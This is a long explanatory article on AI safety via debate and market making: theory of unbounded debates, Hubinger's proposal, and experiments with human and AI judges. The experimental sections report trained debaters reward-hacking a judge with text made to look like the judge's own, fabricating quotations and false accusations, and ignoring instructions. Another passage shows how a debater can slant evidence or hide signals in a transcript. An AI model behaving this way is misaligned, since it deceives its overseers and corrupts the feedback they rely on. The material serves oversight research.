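With a random ending, a lie that takes 20 steps to expose will probably survive, even if a debater tells it in the opening statement. Christiano thought debate didn't seem to work under such a rule. His induction starts from a debate with no steps left and builds up to longer ones, but with a random ending the debaters are always in the same position, so the induction has no base case. A fixed limit also helps against endless arguments like Bob's about 2 + 2. If everyone knows that 20 steps remain, the judge can see that an argument with 1,000 levels won't reach its end.

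Demski remained concerned about circular arguments too large for a debate to expose, and about argument trees whose flaws lie below the debate's depth limit. Christiano thought that neither should persuade a careful judge. When such an argument reaches the limit, the judge is very uncertain about the last claim, and so should be uncertain about the original answer. But a correct argument that needs more steps than the debate allows also ends on an unproved claim, so the judge should be uncertain about that answer too. A judge who follows Christiano's standard avoids overconfidence in either argument, but still can't tell which is correct.

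For this reason, Demski preferred to defend a more modest use of debate, for questions whose answers a person could fully understand once someone had found them. Kosoy thought debate would still be valuable for such questions, because an AI system might find the answers far faster than all of humanity could. Christiano said he mostly cared about the ambitious version, in which the argument is too large for the judge ever to see in full.

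## Whether a debate that never ends can still converge on a right answer

A debate with no length limit could give the judge a right answer in two ways. It could end by reaching something decisive that the judge can check, after which no further statement matters. Or it could converge in the limit, which means that the debate continues but the verdict changes only finitely many times. In that case, people may not know when the last change has happened.

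### A program that may never halt

Two computer programs each try one set of positive whole numbers after another and halt when they find a solution. The first looks for three fourth powers that add up to a fourth power, and the second looks for two cubes that add up to a cube. In each case, Alice says the program will halt and Bob says it will run forever. The judge knows no number theory but can run a program for as many steps as Alice names.

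Alice can end the first debate with one statement, because 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. She names the step at which the program reaches these numbers. The judge runs the program to that step and it halts, so Bob has no reply.

In the second debate, Alice names a million steps, then a billion, and each time the program is still running. The judge's verdict is "no" from the start and never changes, and it is right because two cubes never add up to a cube. But running the program can't show that the verdict is right, because however long the program has run, it could still halt on the next step.

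Bob could end this debate with a proof about cubes. But no reliable set of proof rules is enough to prove, for every program that runs for ever, that it never stops. If one were, a computer could work out whether any program stops by running it while searching for a proof that it doesn't. Eventually, either the program would stop or the search would find a proof. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can work out the answer for every program. So for some programs, Bob is right and the verdict stays "no" for ever, but he cannot prove it.

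Real computers have limited memory, so a program that halts must do so within a fixed number of steps. But with 1,000 bits of memory, that number is about 10³⁰¹, which is more steps than any judge could wait for.

### Verdicts that are right in the end

In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965), the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked which questions a computer could settle if it were allowed to revise its answers. The computer prints a series of yes-or-no answers to a question. It may change its answer any finite number of times, and its last answer must be right, but nobody has to be able to tell which answer is the last. E. Mark Gold published the same idea in the same issue of the journal. Problems that can be solved this way are now called computable in the limit.

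A person who always accepts the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and is right from then on. But Putnam wrote that even after the right answer has appeared, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer."

Four questions show how verdicts can behave. For the third, the judge runs 100 programs in parallel and changes the verdict whenever one halts. For the fourth, the judge runs the program on inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn, answering "no" during each run and "yes" briefly when it finishes.

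| Question | If the true answer is yes | If the true answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is 1,023 prime? | The check ends | The check ends |
| Does this program halt? | The verdict changes once, to "yes", and the debate ends | "No" stands for ever |
| Do an odd number of these 100 programs halt? | At most 99 changes, the last to "yes" | At most 100 changes, ending on "no" |
| Does this program halt on every input? | The verdict flips for ever | The verdict eventually stays at "no" |

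If 37 of the 100 programs have halted, the current verdict is "yes", but it may change up to 63 more times or not at all. The judge can be certain only if all 100 halt.

The fourth question is harder because the verdict never settles when the true answer is yes. Another rule might work better for some programs, but no rule that a computer can follow eventually settles on the right answer for all of them. The verdict at any given moment is therefore poor evidence of the true answer, as it would be in a debate where every statement has a convincing reply.

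Putnam also considered procedures that change their answer at most k times, where k is the same for every question of a given kind. These procedures can settle exactly the questions that combine a fixed number of halting questions using "and", "or" and "not". For example, deciding whether one program halts and another runs forever takes at most two changes. The judge starts with "no", changes to "yes" if the first program halts while the second is still running, and changes back to "no" if the second halts too.

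A limit on the number of changes doesn't limit how long they take. The halting question needs only one change, but no computable formula gives the time the judge must wait for it. If one did, the judge could solve the halting problem by running the program for that long and checking whether it had halted. The longest time that a halting program of a given length can run therefore grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. So no general rule for the length of a debate could guarantee that the last change has happened.

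### What a fixed number of statements can settle

The PSPACE theorem assumes limits on the length of each statement and on the judge's time. Suppose instead that statements can have any finite length and the judge's check can take any amount of time, as long as it always finishes. Each statement still adds a quantifier, but a short debate can now settle questions that no computer can.

| Statements | Question | What the debaters say |
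|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the program halt? | Alice names a step |
| 2 | Does it run for ever on some input? | Alice names an input, and Bob names a step by which he says it halts |
| 3 | Does it halt on every input above some number? | Alice names a number, Bob names a larger input, and Alice names a step by which it halts |

In each debate, the judge runs the program for the number of steps named in the final statement. That number is always finite, so the judge can always finish.

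The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions by how many alternating quantifiers they need. A question is at the n-th level if the answer is yes exactly when there is an x such that for every y there is a z, and so on for n quantifiers, such that these values pass a check that always finishes. A debate of n statements in which Alice speaks first settles all of these questions, by the same argument as in the PSPACE theorem. It settles no others, because the claim that Alice can win such a debate is itself a formula with n quantifiers.

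Each extra statement lets a debate settle more questions, because each level of the hierarchy contains questions that the level below doesn't. Nobody has proved the same for the polynomial version of the hierarchy. If the number of statements may also depend on the question, perfect debaters can settle every claim about whole numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and logic.

By Putnam's theorem, computation in the limit can answer exactly those questions in this hierarchy for which both "yes" and "no" can be put in the second-level form. In a debate on such a question, the defender of the right answer, whether "yes" or "no", can speak first and win with one statement from each side. *on the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) calls the result the Limit Lemma and credits it to Shoenfield.

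The question of whether a program halts on a given input passes this test. If the program halts, the debater defending "yes" can name the step at which it stops. If it doesn't, the opening statement hardly matters, because the opponent has to name a step and will be wrong. The question of whether a program halts on every input fails the test. A debater defending "no" can open by naming an input on which the program runs forever, but a debater defending "yes" can't cover every input in one finite statement.

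All of this assumes perfect debaters, and no AI system could be one. If Alice were a program that always gave an answer, and always named the right step when there was one, anyone could solve the halting problem by asking her for a step and checking it. Turing proved that no program can solve that problem. A judge can conclude that there is no such step if a perfect Alice fails to name one, but a real AI system may fail because it hasn't found the step. The hierarchy therefore measures what a judge could check if the debaters already knew what to say.

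### Questions that no argument can prove

Whether a program halts has a correct answer, even if nobody can find it. For questions about morality, the future or lost facts, people also have to decide what would make an answer correct.

In their exchange about Plato's lunch, Demski and Shah used at least four meanings of "correct":

| An answer is correct if | Correct answer about Plato's lunch |
|---|---|
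| it is true | Fish |
| it has a supporting argument that no reply ultimately defeats | Nobody can tell |
| people would want an AI system to give it if they knew everything the system knew | Nobody can tell, but perhaps a guess based on Greek diets |
| people would be justified in believing it after long reflection | The same |

The last two meanings differ on questions such as how one experiences the colour red, which Shah gives as an example of something an AI system might know but be unable to justify to people. He would have preferred to say that an honest answer reports what the AI system believes, but he saw no easy way to define a system's beliefs.

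Demski thought the word "correct" was too vague. He wanted debate to avoid mistakes, and wasn't trying to show that it gives the best answer the available information allows. In his version of debate, if Alice gives a true answer without an argument, Bob can fairly object that she hasn't supported it, and he earns points for doing so. Demski made the same point about problems in PSPACE. A debater might lack an argument that would convince the judge, even if an ideal organisation of people could work out the answer.

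The verdict that nobody can tell what was eaten at a historical meal resembles the verdict that a program never halts. A newly discovered letter describing the meal would overturn it, but no finite search of archives and ruins can prove that no such letter exists. So even if the verdict is never overturned, nobody would be justified in calling it final.

Forecasts also show how justified belief can differ from truth. Suppose a debate settles on a 10% chance of rain on a certain day next year, and it rains. The debaters may still have given the best answer available, since the day hadn't happened yet and their evidence supported only a probability. One rainy day can't show that the debate went wrong, though many such forecasts can show whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

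Moral questions have no eventual outcome that everyone would accept as the answer. Two judges with different values may reach opposite verdicts that no further argument would change. If moral claims are true or false regardless of what people think, at least one judge has converged on a wrong answer. If a moral claim is instead correct when a person would accept it after reflection, both judges may be right by their own standards.

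### A belief that no further argument would move

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed a training method that aims to predict what a person would believe after hearing every relevant argument. The answer to a question is the belief that no further argument would change, which Hubinger calls a sort of reflective equilibrium.

The method uses two AI models, a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

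1. The predictor estimates the probability that the person will end up answering yes.
2. The adversary gives the argument it expects to change that estimate most, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

The adversary earns the size of each change it causes. The predictor pays a penalty for each estimate. If the estimate is p and the person's final probability is p*, the penalty is

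−p* log p − (1 − p*) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals p*. Suppose the question is whether a town should close a road to cars, and the person's final probability is 35%.

| Latest argument | Estimate | Adversary earns | Predictor's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – | 0.774 |
| Accidents on the road | 85% | 0.25 | 1.290 |
| Ambulances use the road | 30% | 0.55 | 0.653 |
| Ambulances could take a side street | 35% | 0.05 | 0.647 |

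The predictor would have received the smallest penalty by saying 35% from the start, so training should teach it to give the final belief immediately. After training, the developers discard the adversary, and users ask only the predictor.

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose shares cost 50 cents, and a trader can do something that raises the event's probability to 80%. The trader can buy 200 shares for $100, and after the change they are worth $160 on average. A trader who can lower the probability to 20% makes the same profit by betting against the event. A stable price suggests that nobody can move the probability further. In Hubinger's method, arguments replace the traders' actions, and the person's final belief replaces the event.

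The adversary must care only about its next move, which Hubinger calls per-step myopia. Suppose it has ten arguments for closing the road and ten against, and each moves the estimate by 0.1. If it presented them all together, they would cancel out and earn it nothing. An adversary that planned ahead could alternate between the two sides and earn 0.1 twenty times. A myopic adversary should instead present all the arguments for one side at once. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage because he thinks developers could more easily check whether a model plans across several steps than how far ahead it plans.

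He also argues that the method should come closer to a person's reflective equilibrium than debate does. A debate contains the best arguments for two positions, while the adversary can argue for any position that might change the person's mind. In the discussion that followed, he said he didn't hold this view very strongly.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models. It describes trading as driving prices towards the traders' collective credence, or how likely they jointly think a claim is to be true. That may differ from Hubinger's target, since a group of models can agree on something that a person would reject after hearing the arguments.

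### Whether the stable belief exists, is unique and is true

Hubinger's definition requires a belief that no argument would change, and there may not be one. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* thought that, for every answer, the adversary could probably say something that would make the person give another, in which case no fixed answer is stable. The same problem arises in a debate where every argument has a convincing reply, except that here the estimate may keep changing instead of favouring the last speaker.

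The commenter's example is a large number of tossed coins. The adversary reveals them one at a time, and the person estimates the number of heads by assuming that half the unseen coins landed heads. Suppose 60 of 100 coins are heads, and there is time to reveal only ten. The person's estimate is 55 if the adversary reveals ten heads and 45 if it reveals ten tails. Whichever coins the adversary chooses, the estimate can't reach 60.

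The adversary also does better by choosing coins unpredictably. If the predictor always knew which coins were coming, it could state the person's final estimate at the start, and the adversary would earn nothing. Hubinger replied that an adversary that considers how its own habits affect the predictor isn't myopic in the sense he requires. The commenter asked how anyone would train an adversary to be myopic in that sense. Hubinger said that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it, and that developers would need further checks on the model's reasoning, which might not work.

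Market making has a separate problem if the number of arguments is limited. To add up N numbers two at a time, it seems to need a number of arguments proportional to N, while debate needs only about log N rounds. Hubinger's solution was to let the adversary cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions. To show that 4, 7, 1 and 8 add up to 20, the adversary could cite the predictor's totals of 11 for the first pair and 9 for the second, so the person would only have to add those. If the predictor is wrong about a single number, the adversary can show the person that number. Once single numbers are right, the same reasoning applies to pairs, then to fours, and so on. Hubinger thought this would extend market making to every problem a computer can solve.

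But the person now has to rely on answers that they can't check, and early in training many of these will be wrong. The wrong answers may also support one another in a circle. The commenter imagined the predictor claiming that 8 − 5 is 2 because 2 + 5 is 8, and that 2 + 5 is 8 because 8 − 5 is 2. The sums stand for calculations so long that the person can check only how one follows from the other. The false pair is then as consistent as the true one, so there can be more than one stable set of beliefs. Hubinger believed that a person could in theory require every argument to rest on smaller questions. The commenter doubted that people could do this in practice, since it is often unclear which of two questions is smaller.

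Another participant expected the predictor to become accurate on small sums first and then on larger ones, because people would find a direct calculation more convincing than a roundabout one. But the participant thought this was less natural for questions that don't involve calculation.

Even a unique stable belief may be false. One commenter imagined a message that tells the person to run out of the room. The person leaves before reading the next argument, so they never change their mind. Hubinger accepts that false arguments may convince people more than true ones, even after they have heard every reply. He hopes that cross-examining copies of the adversary would expose some of the lies.

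Reflection may also take longer than training allows. A commenter asked what would have happened if someone in 1690 had used such a system to ask whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries and still disagree. If training stopped after a fixed number of arguments, the predictor might learn to report what a person would think at that point, which could depend on little more than their background and temperament. Hubinger intended training to continue until the estimates converged, but said he couldn't predict what the model would do with a question that took longer to settle than any it had seen.

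### What a thoughtful person would conclude

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael (2024) treats as defensible the claim that scalable oversight will arrive at any conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. He objects to a bolder claim that people sometimes build on it, which is that if debate makes an AI system truthful, people can ask it what the right thing to do is, and this solves the whole problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

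Michael thinks the bolder claim fails because nobody has a suitable way to grade answers about what a particular person wants. One of the two gaps he identifies, the specification gap, is the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In the holiday debate, a traveller might ask for the warmest destination but mainly want to see a friend in Alaska. A judge who sees only the request will choose Bali, and a longer debate about temperatures won't reveal the mistake.

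Developers could ask the traveller to judge the debate, but Michael sees problems with this too. The debaters have to know what the traveller values to raise the relevant points, and travellers value different things. To train at scale, developers would also need an AI model that stands in for the judge. Michael thinks people can agree on reasonable standards of evidence, so one model might represent those standards. But a model of people's wishes would have to represent many different people, and might fail with someone unlike those in its training data.

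The idealisation gap is the difference between what people think they want and what they would want if they understood themselves and their situation better. A traveller may expect a week on a beach to be restful and then find it dull. The ideal judge would be a wiser version of the traveller, but no such person exists to give feedback.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael proposes experiments in which an AI system helps people reflect on their wishes and state them better. The reflection counts as a success if the person later agrees that the new wishes are an improvement. Michael concedes that someone could manipulate the person into agreeing, so he thinks researchers would have to find out when such judgements are trustworthy and design the process to avoid the cases where they aren't. For him, how the person came to hold an opinion therefore matters as well as whether it is stable.

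### True verdicts and slanted evidence

A debate can settle its question correctly and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice truthfully argues that it is, but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form a view about who is to blame, a question nobody has debated.

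A true answer usually has many good arguments, so a debater can choose which one to give. Holland and colleagues illustrate this with a search for any marked item in a list, where one half contains three-quarters of the marked items. A random search ends in that half three times out of four. Every item it returns is a correct answer, but the choice of item also carries information about the list. If Alice controls the search, she can favour either half without ever giving a wrong answer.

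They also prove a result about doubly-efficient debate for tasks involving chance, where Alice states the probability of each step and Bob may challenge it. To signal one of two hidden messages, Alice could raise every probability by a small amount, Δ, for one message and lower it by Δ for the other. The protocol has to tolerate small errors because both debaters estimate the probabilities from samples. In the simplest case, where K is 1, Alice can shift each probability by almost 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Her chance of winning then stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the task's true chance of giving "yes".

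Each shift reveals little, but the shifts add up. Over T steps, Alice changes the expected number of "yes" results by about Δ × T, while chance alone makes that number vary in proportion to the square root of T. The signal starts to be distinguishable from chance when T is comparable to 1/Δ², or about six million steps for a shift of 1/2,400. Until the message is fully revealed, the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. A longer debate therefore gives Alice more opportunity to influence what the judge learns, even if the verdict stays the same.

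As a partial remedy, Bob can also challenge the average error over the last W steps. A shift of 1/2,400 is too small to detect in one step but can be detected over 256 steps. If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts the probabilities by this much wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work to check the longer stretch, and detecting a shift one-tenth as large would require a stretch 100 times as long.

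The check tests for a steady drift in one direction. If Alice raised some probabilities and lowered others in a prearranged pattern, the errors could cancel out in the average. The check also doesn't stop her from choosing between arguments that are all true, as in the bridge example. The theorems measure how much information a transcript contains, not whether a human judge would notice the hint or believe it.

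## What experiments show about adding rounds and about training debaters

The first test of debate used images instead of arguments. In 2018, Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels and made it the judge. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing one pixel each. With random pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when it saw four and 59.4% when it saw six. When the debaters chose the pixels, those figures rose to 85.2% and 88.9%, so a third round added 3.7 percentage points. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because in the debates the judge only had to choose between two digits instead of ten.

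Debates in words were less successful at first. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for one or two turns about questions from QuALITY, a hard reading-comprehension dataset based on long texts. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates didn't make the judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues had better results in 2023 with debaters who could read a story that the judge couldn't. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Debate did better when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

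*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same hidden-text design with AI debaters and found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. It also found that extra rounds helped judges in consultancy but not in debate. The AI judges were overconfident and the human judges underconfident, so near certainty from an AI judge may not mean it is close to a settled answer.

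These results are hard to generalise because the text was hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of the benefit may have come from debaters finding useful quotations. A judge supervising a more capable AI system may have all the evidence and still be unable to assess that evidence.

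### Opinions before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues gave human judges questions they were likely to get wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and grouped the judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. Each judge chose between two claims, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

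Before the debate, 38 of the 92 judges (41.3%) were right, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) were. Consultancy made no significant difference, with 51.3% right before and 48.8% after. Debate therefore made judges more accurate, but more than two in five still chose the false claim, compared with the half expected from guessing.

Judges who were more confident were right somewhat more often. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed their answers in groups, 61.3% were right after reading the debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy by only one more percentage point, and 27.6% of the judgements met it.

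AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. The table shows judges that had no beliefs added by the researchers.

| AI judge | Right before | Right after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

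In another experiment, the team instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read the same debates, but accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among those given a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those given a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. An instruction to believe something is a poor substitute for a belief, however, because a model that ignores good arguments may just be following the instruction.

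Carro and colleagues recorded judges' opinions only before and after the debate, so their figures don't show whether judges were still changing their minds at the end. A judge who switched sides after every statement could give the same two answers as one who settled after the first statement.

### What later rounds add

Elasky and colleagues came closer to measuring this by removing the later statements. In their debates, one model proposed a solution and a critic decided whether to agree with it. The two then exchanged two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one grid of colours into another.

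The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
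| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, dropping the second round left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged and did not measurably change the score. The whole gain came from the critic's first message. In the other two pairings, neither the short nor the full debate helped.

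Debate helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked what the critic said. The two weaker judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) described the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge, in a June update that added mathematics problems. But the judge's ability to solve the tasks unaided doesn't explain the original results. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't. Five pairings on two kinds of task are too few to separate these explanations.

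These tasks may also favour short debates. If a program is wrong, a critic can name an input on which it fails. The judge can work through that input after one step of argument, so a second round has little to add. The result is much weaker evidence about questions that need ten steps of argument.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a third turn in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). The group wanted to predict the effects of training without the expense of changing a model's weights. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, or about 52,500 texts at a cost of roughly $500. A weaker model acted as judge and scored the exchanges. The group could then select the solutions, critiques or rebuttals that scored best, to imitate the pressure that training would put on each debater.

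Extra turns can protect against a judge's mistakes, but not on every kind of task. On programming problems with no critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest made the proposer win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic reversed this decline in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but reduced it on formal proofs in Lean. For the proofs, giving the proposer more time to think worked better than adding a debate. The main tests covered only 28 questions, and the judge had to score answers without reasoning first.

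*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that the benefit of a third turn depended on the judge. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems with one turn (the solution alone), two turns (adding a critic), or three turns (adding a rebuttal as well). With their standard judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from the rebuttal. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, three turns worked better than two, and two better than one. Training with three turns and the weakened judge made the model almost as accurate as training with two turns and the standard judge.

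### The measured advantage of speaking last

If every argument has a convincing reply, whoever speaks last should win. Several experiments have found that AI judges favour later speakers, though this doesn't establish that every argument has such a reply. *Debatrix* (2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of British Parliamentary debates, in which four teams speak in a fixed order. GPT-4 always chose one of the two teams in the second half, usually the last to speak. The paper suggests that when the arguments are similarly strong, the last team benefits from being able to refute the others without being refuted. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* also found that the second debater had an advantage when the sides took turns.

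The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. The AI judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* sometimes chose answer A over answer B even after the researchers swapped the arguments. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders to offset this bias. Averaging over the two orders stops the bias from favouring either side, but an individual judge may still reach a verdict for the wrong reason.

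### When copies of a model talk until they agree

In multi-agent debate without a judge, the AI agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), model this as a form of Bayesian reasoning. An agent considers several ways of understanding the question, each written θ. The probability that it gives a particular new answer is proportional to

Σ P(new answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × Π P(answer of agent j | θ)

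where the sum is over every θ and the product is over every agent. The first three factors describe what the agent would do alone. The product describes the influence of the others, and treats each answer as a separate piece of evidence.

Suppose an agent initially thinks the right understanding of a question is three times as likely as the wrong one, and each answer it reads is twice as likely under the understanding that answer supports as under the other. If four agents give the wrong answer and two give the right one, the odds of the wrong understanding are multiplied by 2⁴/2², or 4, which makes them 4 to 3 in its favour. With eight wrong answers and four right ones, the factor is 16 and the odds are 16 to 3. Doubling the number of agents makes the majority far more persuasive, even though the share of wrong answers is the same.

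Estornell and Liu prove that the chance of another round changing identical agents' most likely understanding approaches zero as the number of agents grows. They also prove that the expected accuracy of the final answers falls as more agents share a misconception. Adding models is unlikely to help if they learned the misconception from similar training data.

To test the first effect, the researchers showed models 11 answers and varied how many agreed. The more often a model saw an answer, the more likely it was to repeat it. In the main experiments, six agents talked for ten rounds. On school-level multiple-choice questions, accuracy went from 73% to 74% for GPT-3.5 and from 66% to 65% for Mistral, a smaller model. But on arithmetic, GPT-3.5 improved from 53% to 88%, so discussion can do more than spread the majority view. A method that removed similar answers between rounds made the agents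 less likely to copy the majority.

*From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested teams built on different models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each team turned a written planning problem into equations and had a solver calculate the answer. If the answers differed, the teams examined each other's work and tried again, for up to three rounds. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 54.1% without debate to 79.3% after one round. Later rounds added little on most benchmarks. On an easier benchmark, accuracy fell from 93.4% after two rounds to 92.5% after three.

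The jump in the first round overstates what the teams gained by talking. Working alone, they scored 79.3% and 78.4% on the same benchmark, and the full system reached 81.1%, so most of the increase only brought the combined system up to the level of its members. Debate had a clearer benefit on a harder set of problems. Both teams were initially wrong on 34% of these, and a judge who could only choose between their original answers would have got all of that 34% wrong. Debate produced the right answer to about a quarter of them.

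Carro and colleagues found that AI judges who discussed a debate after reading it tended to move towards the majority's answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Judges sometimes adopted the majority view even when it was wrong. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

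Among human judges, voting was about as accurate as discussion. The researchers calculated group votes from answers the judges had already given. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Among the people who discussed their answers, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. A unanimous answer shows that the participants agree, but they may agree because they share an error or because the minority has given in.

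### Whether trained debaters become honest

Experiments with fixed models can't show how training would change the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself about stories. The judge could see only quotations from the stories. The paper measured the debaters' skill by how often they beat versions from other stages of training. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method tested in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters improved. An earlier AI judge had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, so the researchers first trained a judge with better calibrated confidence.

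These debaters didn't choose their positions and had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The result supports the idea that skilled debate helps a judge, but it doesn't show that debaters would choose to defend the correct answer.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a debater called Alice chose its own answer to a mathematics problem and wrote a solution. A second debater, Bob, criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. Both debaters were copies of one Gemini model, which the researchers trained with the judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers used them to measure progress.

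Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included text written to look as if it came from the judge or another participant. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The improvement in peak accuracy was small, but the model also avoided the later decline. Avoiding that decline matters for questions with no answer key, because developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

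Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In some runs the researchers told him to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward for attacking them. Early in training he often conceded, but later he rarely did. Some of his criticisms identified steps Alice had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. When Alice could reply, she learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations.

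Despite this, Alice's answers could improve as long as right answers were still more likely to win, because false criticism hurt right and wrong answers alike. The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned during training to ignore the instruction. When they instructed Bob to mislead the weakened judge as well, he still fabricated claims after training, but Alice's accuracy rose anyway. This fits Shah's observation that once the first debater has given the right answer, the second has no honest way to win. The paper also describes parallel work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver likewise became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge.

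### Looking for a training cycle

Irving and colleagues warned that honest debaters might forget how to catch lies, which could let dishonesty return. A steady win rate can't rule this out, because both debaters may be changing at the same speed. The DeepMind team therefore matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from up to 5% of the training run earlier or later.

At first, newer versions of each debater did better against the same opponent. Bob's improvement faded after about a quarter of the training run and Alice's after about 40%, roughly when her accuracy levelled off. The researchers saw no clear cycle of new tricks and counters. Such a cycle should have kept newer versions beating slightly older opponents, though a slow one could be hard to detect over such short intervals.

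The experiment also never reached the point where the predicted cycle would begin. Even at her best, Alice was wrong on about a quarter of new problems, so Bob still had plenty of practice in finding errors. Testing the prediction properly would require training debaters until they are nearly always right, then continuing long enough for the unused skill of finding errors to fade.

Researchers also disagree about whether Bob needs to learn. Arcadia Alignment found that choosing stronger critiques did not significantly improve the proposer's accuracy, and that a critic working from a fixed prompt was enough on most questions. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, however, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and the team concluded that Bob had to train alongside Alice. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment chose among texts that an unchanged model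 had already written, whereas months of training could teach Alice new tricks that a fixed Bob had never encountered. Arcadia Alignment's samples were also too small to detect a modest benefit from a better critic.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

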